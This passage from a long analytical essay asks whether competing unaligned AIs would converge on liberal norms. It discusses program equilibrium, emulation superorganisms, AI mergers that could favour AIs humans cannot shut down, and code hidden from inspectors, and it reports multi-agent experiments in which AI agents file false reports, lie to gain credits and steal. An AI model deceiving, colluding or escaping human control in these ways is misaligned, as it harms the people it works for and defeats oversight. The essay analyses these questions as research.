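| Copying | Helps among copies | Hurts |
| Reproduction to the limit of resources | Helps only where it pays | Hurts |
| Value merging | Helps | Makes them unnecessary among members |

### Power, patience and single-minded goals

Suppose one AI has 30 of the world's 100 units of military strength, seventy others have 1 unit each, and allies can add their strength together. The large AI is more powerful than anybody, in Millidge's phrase, but not more powerful than everybody, because 31 of the others could stop it. It has to prevent them from uniting, but it can do that without pleasing all of them. With 21 allies, it would have 51 units and could rob the other 49 AIs. Like a political leader who needs only a few supporters, it would have reason to cooperate with some agents but little reason to grant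 rights to all. If it had 51 units of its own, it wouldn't need allies.

The size of such gaps may depend on timing. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on whether the future will have one AI power or several, starts from the idea that a single power is likely if the first power-seeking AI gains strength quickly compared with the time before a second one appears. The essay describes this idea as too vague to settle the question, since other factors may also be important.

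Trade is easy for people partly because they want many different things. Someone with plenty of wine and no bread can swap a few bottles for a baker's loaves, and both gain. Millidge points out that an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers would have much less to trade, because both want steel and neither can use what the other has taken. They could still gain by specializing, if one was better at mining and the other at smelting, and both would gain by avoiding a war. But tolerance would be harder for them than for a Catholic whose neighbour becomes a Protestant. The Catholic has as much bread as before, while every stapler uses steel that the first AI wants for paperclips.

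AIs don't age, so they may care about a much more distant future than people do. This would make the threat of losing future trade a stronger deterrent. There may also be no known final exchange in which they could cheat without losing later trade. Millidge adds that AIs could have better memories, so they might remember bad behavior from 60 years ago that people may have forgotten. But reputation works only if offenders remain recognizable. Unlike a human thief, who has one body, a program might copy itself to another computer and start again under a new name.

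Patience can also make conquest more attractive. Suppose an AI could give up 20 units this year to seize a position that brings it 1 extra unit in every later year. If its discount factor d is 0.9, the extra units are worth d/(1 − d) = 9 today, so it leaves its neighbours alone. If d is 0.99, they are worth 99, so it attacks. The same increase in patience would also make it a more reliable trading partner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

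Easy calculation would help AIs find good deals, but it also weakens rules that agents follow only to save effort. Rights are particularly vulnerable, because having a right means that others leave you alone without first working out whether they would gain by interfering.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Programs could in principle show each other the code that determines what they will do. This can let them cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even if they meet only once and nobody else hears about it. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs that can read each other's code, where neither side could do better by using a different program.

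The simplest example is CliqueBot, a program described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014). It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the solar and factory AIs' payoffs, two CliqueBots get 3 each, and a program that defects against one gets only 1. But as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, this kind of cooperation is very fragile. Adding a comment to one program's code would end it, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

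Barasz and colleagues therefore study FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. If two FairBots tried to predict each other by simulation, the simulations would never end. But searching for a proof works. To see why, let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true the other way round.
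2. So if there is a proof of P, both will cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that if a suitable formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.
4. The system can prove step 2, so it can prove P. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the same derivation and checks that neither side would gain by switching programs. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so the defecting program gets 1 instead of 3. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, which matters for a society of AIs with different origins.

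Barasz and colleagues prefer another program, PrudentBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it but would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but exploits a program that always cooperates. They defend this exploitation with the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but nobody thinks the person owes it anything in return.

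The example is convincing for viruses, but PrudentBot would treat a trusting person the same way, and so would Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Both programs reward only conditional cooperation, so an agent that is harmless whatever happens gets nothing from either.

Agents that can read code can also enforce norms unrelated to fairness. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects. More generally, a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code, so no program does best against all opponents. Like punishment in human groups, code inspection could support secure rights, but it could equally support a rule that every AI must share its neighbours' goals. An AI with an unpopular goal could not then keep it private.

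Program equilibrium doesn't settle how to divide the gains either. In games with several good outcomes, versions of FairBot and PrudentBot still have to bargain over which one they get. Even if agents can all read each other's code, Barasz and colleagues find it harder to imagine three of them agreeing on how to split a prize than two of them cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma.

They don't claim to show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice. Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations. Current AIs are even less suited to reading each other's code, because most of what they do depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands. The forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

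### Copies and superorganisms

A successful person who wants to do more has to hire other people, who have their own aims and can leave. A successful AI could instead run more copies of itself. The economist Robin Hanson told Gizmodo that one could train a single good lawyer and then make a billion copies. He was discussing emulations, or "ems", which are programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain.

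Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. For example, a group could save a worker's state when it was fresh and concentrating well, run a copy from that state whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterward. Shulman thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour. Members of a superorganism would accept being deleted, which workers who cared about their own survival would resist.

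The group could also find out which copies to trust by testing a saved emulation in thousands of staged situations. It could then run new copies from the same state and replace them before experience changed their values. An army or police force of such copies would have no disloyal generals. Shulman's paper is about emulations, but his January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent software in general.

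This cooperation would be very close but not liberal, because individual copies would have no secure right even to exist. Superorganisms could also be dangerous neighbours. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a surprise attack, though retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's own population. A society of individuals would regard that loss as a disaster, but a superorganism could replace the dead copies using the hardware it captured, and would consider their loss no worse than ordinary deletion.

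On the other hand, Shulman suggests that superorganisms could make reliable treaties. Each would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, and any member could alert the world to a violation. The participants would restrict the team to short public messages and regularly reset its members to an earlier saved state, so they couldn't bring military secrets home. A network of such treaties could become a singleton. He thinks it could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian system.

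Hanson disagrees with much of this in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He notes that values are often shared closely within organisms and small teams, but much less within nations and species, which suggests that sharing values becomes harder in larger groups. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. A group that keeps returning to the same saved state would therefore innovate less. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits. Before copying itself, an em could agree that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Agents would have to be willing to accept such terms, but they would not need to be devoted to a superorganism.

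In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes a possible society of ems in which most earn close to subsistence wages and work most of the time, and many are temporary copies that end after a short task. According to Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, he expects nearly all ems to descend from at most about a thousand people and to form competing clans with billions or even trillions of members.

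Wages would be low because ems could reproduce so quickly. Suppose an em earns 10 units a day and the computer it runs on costs 4. Making another copy is profitable, so the number of ems grows until wages fall to 4. An em that then spent 5% of its day helping strangers would earn only 3.8 and couldn't pay for its computer. If it helped other ems who later gave it at least as much in return, it could survive. This kind of competition therefore preserves cooperation that is repaid, but eliminates other generosity.

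An article on Econlib (2016) objects that Hanson doesn't take selection far enough. It argues that if employers can copy whichever workers they like, most ems would probably be copies of humble workaholics who are content to serve. Such a society might be very peaceful, but only because hardly anyone in it would demand better treatment.

Hanson's own picture isn't especially liberal. In a talk on the book, he predicted that ems would adopt religious attitudes like those of farming societies and form a class hierarchy based on how fast their minds run. Morris's theory that farmers came to value hierarchy because it suited their way of life makes this at least plausible. Ems would have property and contracts and inherit human psychology, but competition could still lead them away from liberal values. AIs that aren't humanlike would lack that psychology, so they might differ more from humans,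 though not necessarily in the same direction.

### Merging instead of trading

AIs might also avoid the need for liberal norms by ceasing to be separate agents. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested this in an online post, *trade or merge?* (2008), which compares two AIs to two corporations that want to work together. If the corporations trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and may miss good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates more trouble with employees who don't share the company's aims. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive for AIs, which could build a new AI to pursue a joint goal.

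Suppose two AIs hold 60% and 40% of the power and compete for 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 30 units, and the winner would take the remaining 70. If each AI's chance of winning equals its share of the power, the stronger one can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 units from fighting and the weaker one 0.4 × 70 = 28. If they merge into one agent that devotes 60 units to the stronger AI's goals and 40 to the weaker one's, both do better.

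A treaty that divided the resources the same way would be less secure. Suppose the stronger AI used its 60 units to build weapons that raised its chance of winning to 90%. It could then expect 63 units from war, so it would break the treaty. The weaker AI could expect only 7 units from that later war, so it might prefer to fight immediately, when it could expect 28. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls this a commitment problem, because the stronger side can't prove that it won't make new demands later. Merging solves the problem if both AIs transfer everything to a common successor, because no separate AI is then left to make demands.

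They would still have to agree on terms. Any split that gives the stronger AI between 42 and 72 units is better for both than fighting. They would also have to specify the joint goal carefully. Suppose the successor valued each paperclip at 0.6 and each staple at 0.4, and a paperclip took as much steel as a staple. It would then make only paperclips, so the AI that wanted staples would refuse to merge. That AI might accept a successor that had to divide the steel 60 to 40. If the prize couldn't be divided, they could build a successor that drew lots with those odds.

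In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai notes that two AIs that are rational under standard decision theory may be willing to merge only into one that isn't. For example, they may want the merged AI to draw lots because only a lottery gives both sides a fair chance, but under the standard theory an agent should never prefer a lottery to every one of its possible outcomes.

Tolerance helps agents with different goals live side by side, so agents that merge completely into one no longer need it. Suppose the solar AI and the factory AI merge with the AI that wants to cover its desert with mosaics. The new agent may still make some mosaics, because its joint goal gives them some weight. But it doesn't need property law to decide who controls the desert, or a norm against interfering with other agents' pointless projects.

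In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai uses this point against Hanson, who had hoped that the law AIs used to keep peace among themselves would also protect human property. Dai replies that AIs that can merge won't need such a law. He adds that an AI designed to let humans shut it down or change it couldn't easily merge with one that didn't allow this. If the ability to merge is a competitive advantage, competition could favour AIs that humans can't control.

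A multipolar world could become a singleton in this way without anyone being conquered. Suppose five AIs have 20 units of power each. Three of them merge and have 60, so the other two merge for protection and have 40. The two new agents are then in the situation described above, and both gain by merging again. None of the five started with more power than the others combined, but they cooperate so well that they become a single agent and their society ends.

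### Would merging work?

Hanson doubts that an AI's values are separate enough from the rest of its mind for another AI to copy them and combine them with its own. They may be scattered through everything it has learned rather than stored as a list of goals. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* similarly objects that merging AIs may be no easier than merging two people if the AIs have no explicit utility functions, or numerical descriptions of what they want. Dai replied in the same discussion that such AIs could instead jointly build a successor with compromise values.

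Building a successor avoids having to combine two existing minds, but the AIs still have to give it the right goals. Unaligned AIs exist because their makers failed at a similar task. More capable AIs might succeed where humans failed, but it would be odd to assume that alignment is very hard for people yet routine in AI diplomacy.

The AIs would also need to check that the successor was what they had agreed to build. Assadi describes the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write harmful code that looks harmless to expert readers. In 2015 the task was to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The winning program changed the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little fissile material could pass as a real weapon and a country could keep weapons it claimed to have dismantled. Similar code in the successor might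 favour paperclips once the AI that wanted staples had given up its resources.

Better tools might have caught this trick, and AIs could be much better than people at finding hidden code, but they could also be better at hiding it. Assadi thinks it is too early to be very confident that future technology will favour transparency over deception. If transparency is incomplete, merging would be riskier, and reputation, contracts and courts would matter more.

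Millidge replies more hopefully that a merged mind would carry its members' values, so it would be less arbitrary than a singleton that maximized paperclips because of one programmer's mistake. But if the members wanted only paperclips and staples, so would the merged mind. Any concern for outsiders would have to come from the members' existing values or from a remaining need for the outsiders' cooperation.

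Physical limits might also prevent a complete merger. Millidge imagines a mind that fills a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. Signals would take several minutes to cross it, so the whole mind might have only one thought in that time. Any AI it sent to another star would need considerable independence, and that AI's values might change. Some parts of the mind might also start reproducing for their own benefit, like cancer cells. He suggests that minds could instead behave like slime moulds, whose cells sometimes come together and then separate again. Such minds would need rules for joining and leaving, which could bring back something like liberal norms.

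### Futures that nobody chose

Even if AIs stay separate, competition may not make them liberal. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition leads the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, and gives the rise of agriculture as an example. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farming societies tended to defeat foragers in fights over territory. Farming spread even though early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease.

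If the convergence claim is right, an evolutionary future would turn out fairly well, because competition would produce cooperative and liberal values that nobody deliberately gave the AIs. But Assadi also discusses less attractive possibilities. Digital minds might become more productive by enjoying their work, or by being terrified of doing it badly. They might even lose conscious experience if it didn't help them compete, an idea Assadi takes from Bostrom.

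Recent history may make competition seem weaker than it usually is. Assadi points out that many people now live far above subsistence, so they can keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Technology has also changed so quickly that selection has had little time to remove institutions that don't suit current conditions. If growth stops while populations keep increasing, both protections from competition could disappear. Liberal societies have had most of their success during this unusual period, so that success is weak evidence of how they would do afterward.

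Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a defensive advantage so large that groups could safely ignore their competitors. Suppose there is a 70% chance of no world government, a 60% chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 50% chance of no such defensive advantage if the other two are absent. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three are absent, its probability is at least 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%, ignoring the possibility of an earlier catastrophe.

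The convergence claim depends on both when AIs coordinate and how strongly. If AIs merged or made unbreakable agreements within a year of meeting, they would still mostly have the goals that training gave them. A singleton could then preserve these goals indefinitely. If effective coordination took a thousand years, competition would have much longer to change what AIs valued, but it could make them greedier as well as more tolerant.

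## What groups of AI agents do in experiments

In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a donation game in which a gift was worth more to the receiver than to the giver. The most successful agents in each generation survived, and newcomers could learn from the survivors' strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents cooperated much more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o agents under the same rules.

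In 2025, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli showed that large populations of language models can settle on shared conventions without anyone in charge. Their agents met in pairs and gained by choosing the same name as their partner, and eventually a single name spread through the population. No agent benefits from breaking the convention, just as no driver benefits from driving on the wrong side of the road. The experiment shows that language models can coordinate, but not that they cooperate when their interests conflict.

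The agents in these experiments differ somewhat from the AIs in the convergence argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that gives the model a description of what is happening and carries out the actions it chooses. The model usually stays the same throughout an experiment, so an agent "learns" from being robbed only because the harness adds a description of the robbery to the text the model receives before its next move.

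### Cooperation in simple games

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for groups. In one version, each of four agents has 10 units and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiply the fund by 1.6 and divide it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 16 units. But an agent gets back only 0.4 units for each unit it contributes, so if one agent contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, it ends up with 22 units and the others with 12 each.

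Models that reason at length before they answer may cooperate less. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, cite a 2025 study by David Guzman Piedrahita and others in which reasoning models became free riders in public goods games. They also cite a study of gossip and reputation games in which reasoning models responded to incentives better than ordinary chat models did. Downes and colleagues think both results occur because reasoning helps a model act on the payoffs it has been told about. If they are right, better reasoning would make agents cooperate when that gives them a higher payoff and defect when it doesn't. Such cooperation is instrumental, which fits the earlier argument that agents have less use for rules when calculation becomes easy.

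Even when agents contribute, we can't tell why from their contributions alone. Four agents might each give 8 units because they copy one another, because they think members ought to give 8, or because they hope to attract better partners. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, argue that only the second case is a norm in the full sense. A norm requires people to expect others to act a certain way and to think that others should.

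To measure this, they had 12 agents play the game above for 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, they privately asked every agent what members typically contribute and what members ought to contribute. They ran this experiment with four small models, ten times for each model and condition. In some conditions the agents could also discuss their plans, or form groups with agents they had rated highly.

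Asking the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 units in all four models, and nothing else the researchers tried did so in every model. Agents' answers also converged when they could discuss their plans. The standard deviation of their answers about typical contributions fell from 0.85 units in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. For their answers about what members ought to give, it fell less, from 1.01 to 0.32. Agents that gave less than they said members should give tended to close about a fifth of the gap in the next round.

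This is better evidence of norms than contributions alone, but asking the questions may have partly created the norms being measured. The harness showed agents their own earlier answers, so a model that has written that members ought to give 8 units may write "8" again just to be consistent. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the questions change the agents' behaviour, and they don't treat the answers as reports of humanlike mental states. The experiment therefore can't show whether any agent valued the norm, as premise 4 of the convergence argument requires.

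Another problem is that language models have read a great deal about games like this one. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, point out that a model told exactly how its choices lead to rewards may recall a strategy from its training. In their simulation, agents share a resource that grows back, such as fish in a lake, but they aren't told the payoffs and have to learn them from what happens to themselves and a few others. They can give up some of their own wealth to punish another agent, and each round they propose rules for the group and vote on them.

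Gupta and colleagues first tested the simulation with programs that followed fixed formulas, and cooperation faded once they switched punishment off. They then ran it with language models in rich and poor environments, with agents that started out either altruistic or selfish. Some models were consistently better than others at sustaining cooperation and forming norms. Hiding the payoffs makes it harder for a model to repeat a memorized answer, but a model trained on text about overfishing can still recognize a lake running out of fish as a familiar problem.

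### Agents that report each other

Premise 3 is that groups have to catch and punish cheats. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied what happens when the cheats can also use the punishment system. They simulated three competitions, in which agents marketed products on social media, ran rival chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. The agents' instructions included rules such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and any agent could report another for breaking them.

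Half the agents in each simulation were "bad". Some ran on a model given extra training on harmful material unrelated to the competitions, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. Others had instructions to win at all costs, and some of those also had hints about misusing reports. In the simplest system, a single report permanently removed the accused agent.

The agents trained on harmful material broke the rules more often and filed false reports against their competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing competition, however, the bad agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this difference to self-interest. Removing any rival helps an advertiser, but an agent that fishes has a particular reason to stop others from overfishing.

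Their best system keeps track of how reliable each accuser has been. In the basic version, an agent with v confirmed reports and f rejected ones has a reputation of

(2 + v)/(3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. A small language model checks an accusation when the reputations behind the reports against an agent add up to at least 2/3. If every false report counted equally, an agent with five confirmed and five rejected reports would still have a reputation of 7/13, or about 0.54, so it could hide its lies among honest reports. Ye and Steinhardt therefore made each further false report count more than the last, by replacing f, the number of false reports, with k(1 + 2 + … + f). If k is 3, the same agent has a reputation of 7/53, or about 0.13, and it would take six reports of that weight to trigger a check.

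The researchers scored each system by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the others, where 1 is no better than chance. Against agents trained on harmful material, the system with the escalating penalty scored 2.76 in the marketing competition and 2.39 in the chatbot competition. The basic reputation system scored 2.30 and 1.41, and removing everyone who was reported scored 1.33 and 1.10. The escalating system came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. A harsher system, which removed anyone whose report failed the check, scored 0.72 in one setting, worse than chance, because it punished honest mistakes.

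These results support the premise that enforcement can work among AI agents, but also show that a group can't rely on punishment without some way to find out which accusations are true. Here, the researchers supplied the rules, the checker and the power to remove agents. A society of unaligned AIs would have to agree on all of these, and each member would have a reason to prefer a checker that favoured it.

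### Five towns

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom in a simulated town. It ran five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents and the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of those four models.

Agents needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out. To earn credits, they presented their achievements to each other and voted on who deserved a grant. They could also give credits away, steal them, punch each other, set fire to buildings and propose laws, which passed if 70% of the agents supported them. The instructions described theft, violence and arson as crimes, but the agents could still commit them.

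The table gives results from one run of each town. The crime counts come from Emergence AI's own web post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the other results come from Akkil and colleagues. A confirmed deception is a false statement that the researchers could check against the town's records.

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
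| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Grok agents were all dead after about four days. Within hours of the start, one agent punched another and the victim hit back, and by the end of the first day five agents had committed violations. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they died within a week because they didn't do what they needed to survive.

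The number of crimes does not explain which towns survived. The Gemini and Grok towns both had about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, counting all ten agents for the whole period, yet everyone survived in one and nobody did in the other. The two towns with the fewest crimes also had opposite results. Peacefulness may help a town survive, but this experiment gives little evidence that it does.

The Claude town looks like the best example of cooperative norms, but it also had the most confirmed deceptions. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and all of them survived, with no recorded crimes. In a typical deception, an agent told several others that it had run out of credits and was about to shut down, when records showed it still had some. The count overstates how common this was, because the same lie told to five neighbours counted as five deceptions. Even so, some agents obtained credits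 by lying while obeying the laws against theft.

It is also unclear how liberal the town was. Agents cast 98% of their votes in favour of proposals, which Emergence AI describes as a "rubber-stamp" pattern. The voting rules may have exaggerated the agreement, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it, possibly before its critics had voted. But one of the town's first laws was a tax on inactive agents, which seems intolerant of those who want to be left alone.

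That law also shows how hard it is to find norms that the agents developed themselves. It was proposed by an agent called Flora, whose instructions said that the economy should punish inaction and suggested using taxes. The instructions also encouraged some of the conflict. They told every agent that it could regain influence through physical dominance, such as punching, but also that violence was a crime. They told the "conflict mediator" to create conflict, including through physical confrontations. The crime counts therefore partly measure what each model does when its instructions conflict.

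### Claude agents in the mixed town

Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its neighbours. The details support a narrower conclusion, because only one of the town's two Claude agents, Kade, committed any violations. Flora, which ran on Gemini in this town, had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade then committed three violations, threatening Flora once and stealing from it twice.

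This looks more like retaliation than learning to approve of theft. Kade attacked only the agent that had attacked it, as a tit-for-tat strategy would. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude town, so we don't know whether it would have reacted the same way there. The episode does show that a model that behaves well among copies of itself may not behave well among other models.

The Grok agents changed more. About 4.6% of their actions were violations in their own town, but only 0.4% were in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding majority restrained them. Yet elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as surrounded by a majority that committed many violations, although two Gemini agents committed 91% of the town's violations. A simpler explanation is that Grok agents hit back when hit, and fewer of their neighbours hit them in the mixed town.

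If living together had given the agents common norms, the differences between models should have shrunk. Some did, and the Grok agents ended up with about the same violation rate as the GPT-5-mini agents. But the Gemini agents' rate was still 4.2%, about a hundred times that of the Claude agents.

These results need caution. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each town "several times" and that its general character stayed the same, but they don't give the number of runs, and their figures describe one run they considered representative. Emergence AI's post reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, while the researchers' paper reports 237 violations. Several of the models were cheaper versions, chosen to limit the cost of running agents for 15 days, and stronger ones might have behaved differently. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. Fortune (2026) calls it an "enterprise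 AI startup", meaning it sells AI to businesses, and the company's post concludes that autonomous AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. The company says it makes no causal claims about the models.

### Did different models end up alike?

Different models in the same circumstances developed different norms in Emergence World, in Vallinder and Hughes's donation game, and in the simulations by Gupta and colleagues. In Emergence World, one town passed dozens of laws, another burned, and a third did hardly anything. This suggests that the pressures of social life were not strong enough to override the models' starting values.

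This is evidence against rapid convergence, but only weak evidence against Millidge's version of the claim. His argument relies on competition among agents over many generations, but no town in Emergence World gained a new agent, so a successful agent had no way to spread its values. The models also stayed the same throughout. An agent could write "never steal" in its diary, but it received no further training that might have made it less inclined to steal.

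The donation game is a more serious problem for the claim because successful strategies could spread in it. But selection acted only on the written strategies that agents passed on, and the underlying models stayed the same, so the game tested cultural change among agents with fixed dispositions. Millidge's argument also requires cultural change, but he expects values to come partly from innate drives, which these agents could not evolve.

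If every town had instead become peaceful and democratic, that would have been very weak evidence for the convergence claim. All four models learned from human writing, much of it in favor of keeping promises and settling disputes by voting, so inheritance would explain the agreement as well as convergence would.

Differences between the models are more informative because what the models have in common can't explain them. Each company chose different training data and further trained its models to behave as it wanted. The most natural explanation for the peaceful Claude town and the violent Grok town is that the agents started with different dispositions. Such dispositions are also inherited, but from each company's choices as well as from human text in general.

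### Following the script

Downes and colleagues argue that language models cooperate because they imitate written descriptions of cooperation, and that they have nothing at stake themselves. A model trained to predict the next word of a story about fishermen doesn't go hungry if the fish run out. They cite a study of Llama-3-8B in which the version trained only to predict text had a stronger tendency to cooperate than the version trained further to follow instructions. This suggests that the tendency came from the text and not from later training in helpfulness, though the study covered only one model and one game.

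They also ran an experiment with 540 agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from a shared stock for eight rounds. In one condition, each agent started with a reserve of 50 units and lost 20 every round. The program permanently removed any agent whose reserve ran out. To last all eight rounds, an agent had to draw an average of (8 × 20 − 50)/8 = 13.75 units a round.

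Downes and colleagues acknowledge a serious flaw in their experiment. The program gave agents everything they asked for (up to 36 units), even if the stock was empty, and never let the stock collapse. Agents could not affect one another, so restraint helped nobody. Yet in the condition with reserves, 22% to 32% of the agents, depending on the model, drew too little and ran out of reserves. The researchers then asked the remaining agents how much they would take if the others took various amounts. None said it would always take as much as possible. In a well-known experiment with a different game, about 30% of people were free riders.

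Downes and colleagues conclude that the agents followed the cooperative story they had been told instead of their actual payoffs. That is plausible, but the agents had reason to believe that the stock was shared and that restraint would help. Some may also have made arithmetic errors. The Claude agents that ran out had drawn an average of 13.4 units, just below the 13.75 they needed, which looks as much like a mistake as like self-sacrifice. There may have been no free riders only because 60 copies of one model with the same instructions tend to give the same answer.

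The accident nevertheless suggests a useful method. Researchers can give agents a story that favors one action, set payoffs that reward another, and see which the agents follow. For example, they could describe a lake that is running out of fish but make the fish population recover faster when agents catch more. Agents that repeated what they had read would limit their catch, while agents that responded to the payoffs would learn to fish more.

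### An experiment that could show convergence

Biologists can tell that birds and bats evolved wings separately because their common ancestor had none. Similarly, an experiment on whether agents converge on the same norms needs agents that start without those norms, or with very different ones, and then face the same pressures. Language models trained on the same human books can't meet the first condition.

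Researchers could instead use agents that learn entirely by trial and error, starting from random settings and without any human text. Simulated worlds for such agents already exist. Melting Pot, a collection that Joel Leibo and others published in 2021, includes some in which individual and group interests conflict. The agents could communicate through signals that have no meaning until the agents give them one.

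The researchers would first raise separate populations in different worlds. One might learn to share and leave others alone in a world that rewards this, while another might learn to obey the strongest agent in a world that rewards obedience. The researchers would then move groups from both populations into new worlds. In some, the agents would have about equal power, and in others one agent could overpower the rest. The agents would keep learning, and successful ones would leave more copies of themselves.

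Suppose the researchers measured the percentage of disputes each group eventually settled by rules instead of force. The table shows invented results that would favour each explanation.

| Starting norms | Power in the new world | If convergence is stronger | If inheritance is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | Equal | 80% | 80% |
| Obedient | Equal | 75% | 25% |
| Tolerant | Unequal | 30% | 75% |
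| Obedient | Unequal | 25% | 20% |

The first row is the same under both explanations, and most experiments with language models resemble it because they put agents with human norms into a setting designed for cooperation. Researchers can distinguish the explanations using the second and third rows. If obedient agents became tolerant once they had equal power, their starting norms couldn't be the reason. Researchers would need to run each combination many times to tell a real difference from luck, and to continue some runs long enough to see whether the groups were still changing.

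To test for liberal norms as well as cooperation, researchers could give the agents different goals. One agent might want to cover a piece of land with mosaics that are useless to the others. If the others could easily take the land but left it alone and protected it from newcomers, they would have something like toleration. The researchers could also vary whether the mosaic maker had anything to trade, and add agents that could neither help nor harm the group.

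Testing whether agents value cooperation for itself would be harder. Researchers could leave some resources that belong to a neighbour and some that belong to nobody unguarded, where no one would see who took them. If an agent took only the unowned resources, it must have noticed the opportunity and had some reason to leave its neighbour's alone. That reason might be habit, so the researchers should repeat the test many times while the agent kept learning. A habit that brought no benefit would probably fade, but training could also wear away a real concern for others if it put the agent at a disadvantage.

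Downes and colleagues propose a related experiment comparing ordinary language models, models whose choices have lasting consequences within a game, and agents trained on those consequences. They predict that only the third group would contain a humanlike mixture of cooperators, free riders and punishers. This would be a good test of whether agents need something at stake to develop this mixture. But if the trained agents began as language models, any norms they developed could still come from human text.

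Agents trained without human text could still inherit norms from the people who design their environment. If the designers include actions for voting and punishing thieves, they have already supplied much of a human society. A stricter experiment would allow only basic actions, such as moving, taking, blocking and signalling, and leave the agents to invent punishment. These agents would be far simpler than the AIs in Millidge's argument, so if they failed to develop liberal norms, that might be because they weren't capable enough. But if groups with very different starting norms became tolerant under the same pressures, that would be stronger evidence for convergence than any experiment with language models has produced so far.

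## Whether trade and law would protect humans with nothing to offer

Suppose the convergence claim is true, and a society of AIs keeps its promises, respects property and takes its disputes to arbitrators. The villagers downstream from the chip factory still have nothing the AIs want and no way of hurting them. The philosopher David Hume considered a very similar case in *Of Justice* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among humans, but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist mistreatment or make anyone regret it. He thought people would be obliged to treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but not as a matter of justice. Nor could the creatures own anything, since they would keep their possessions only as long as people allowed it.

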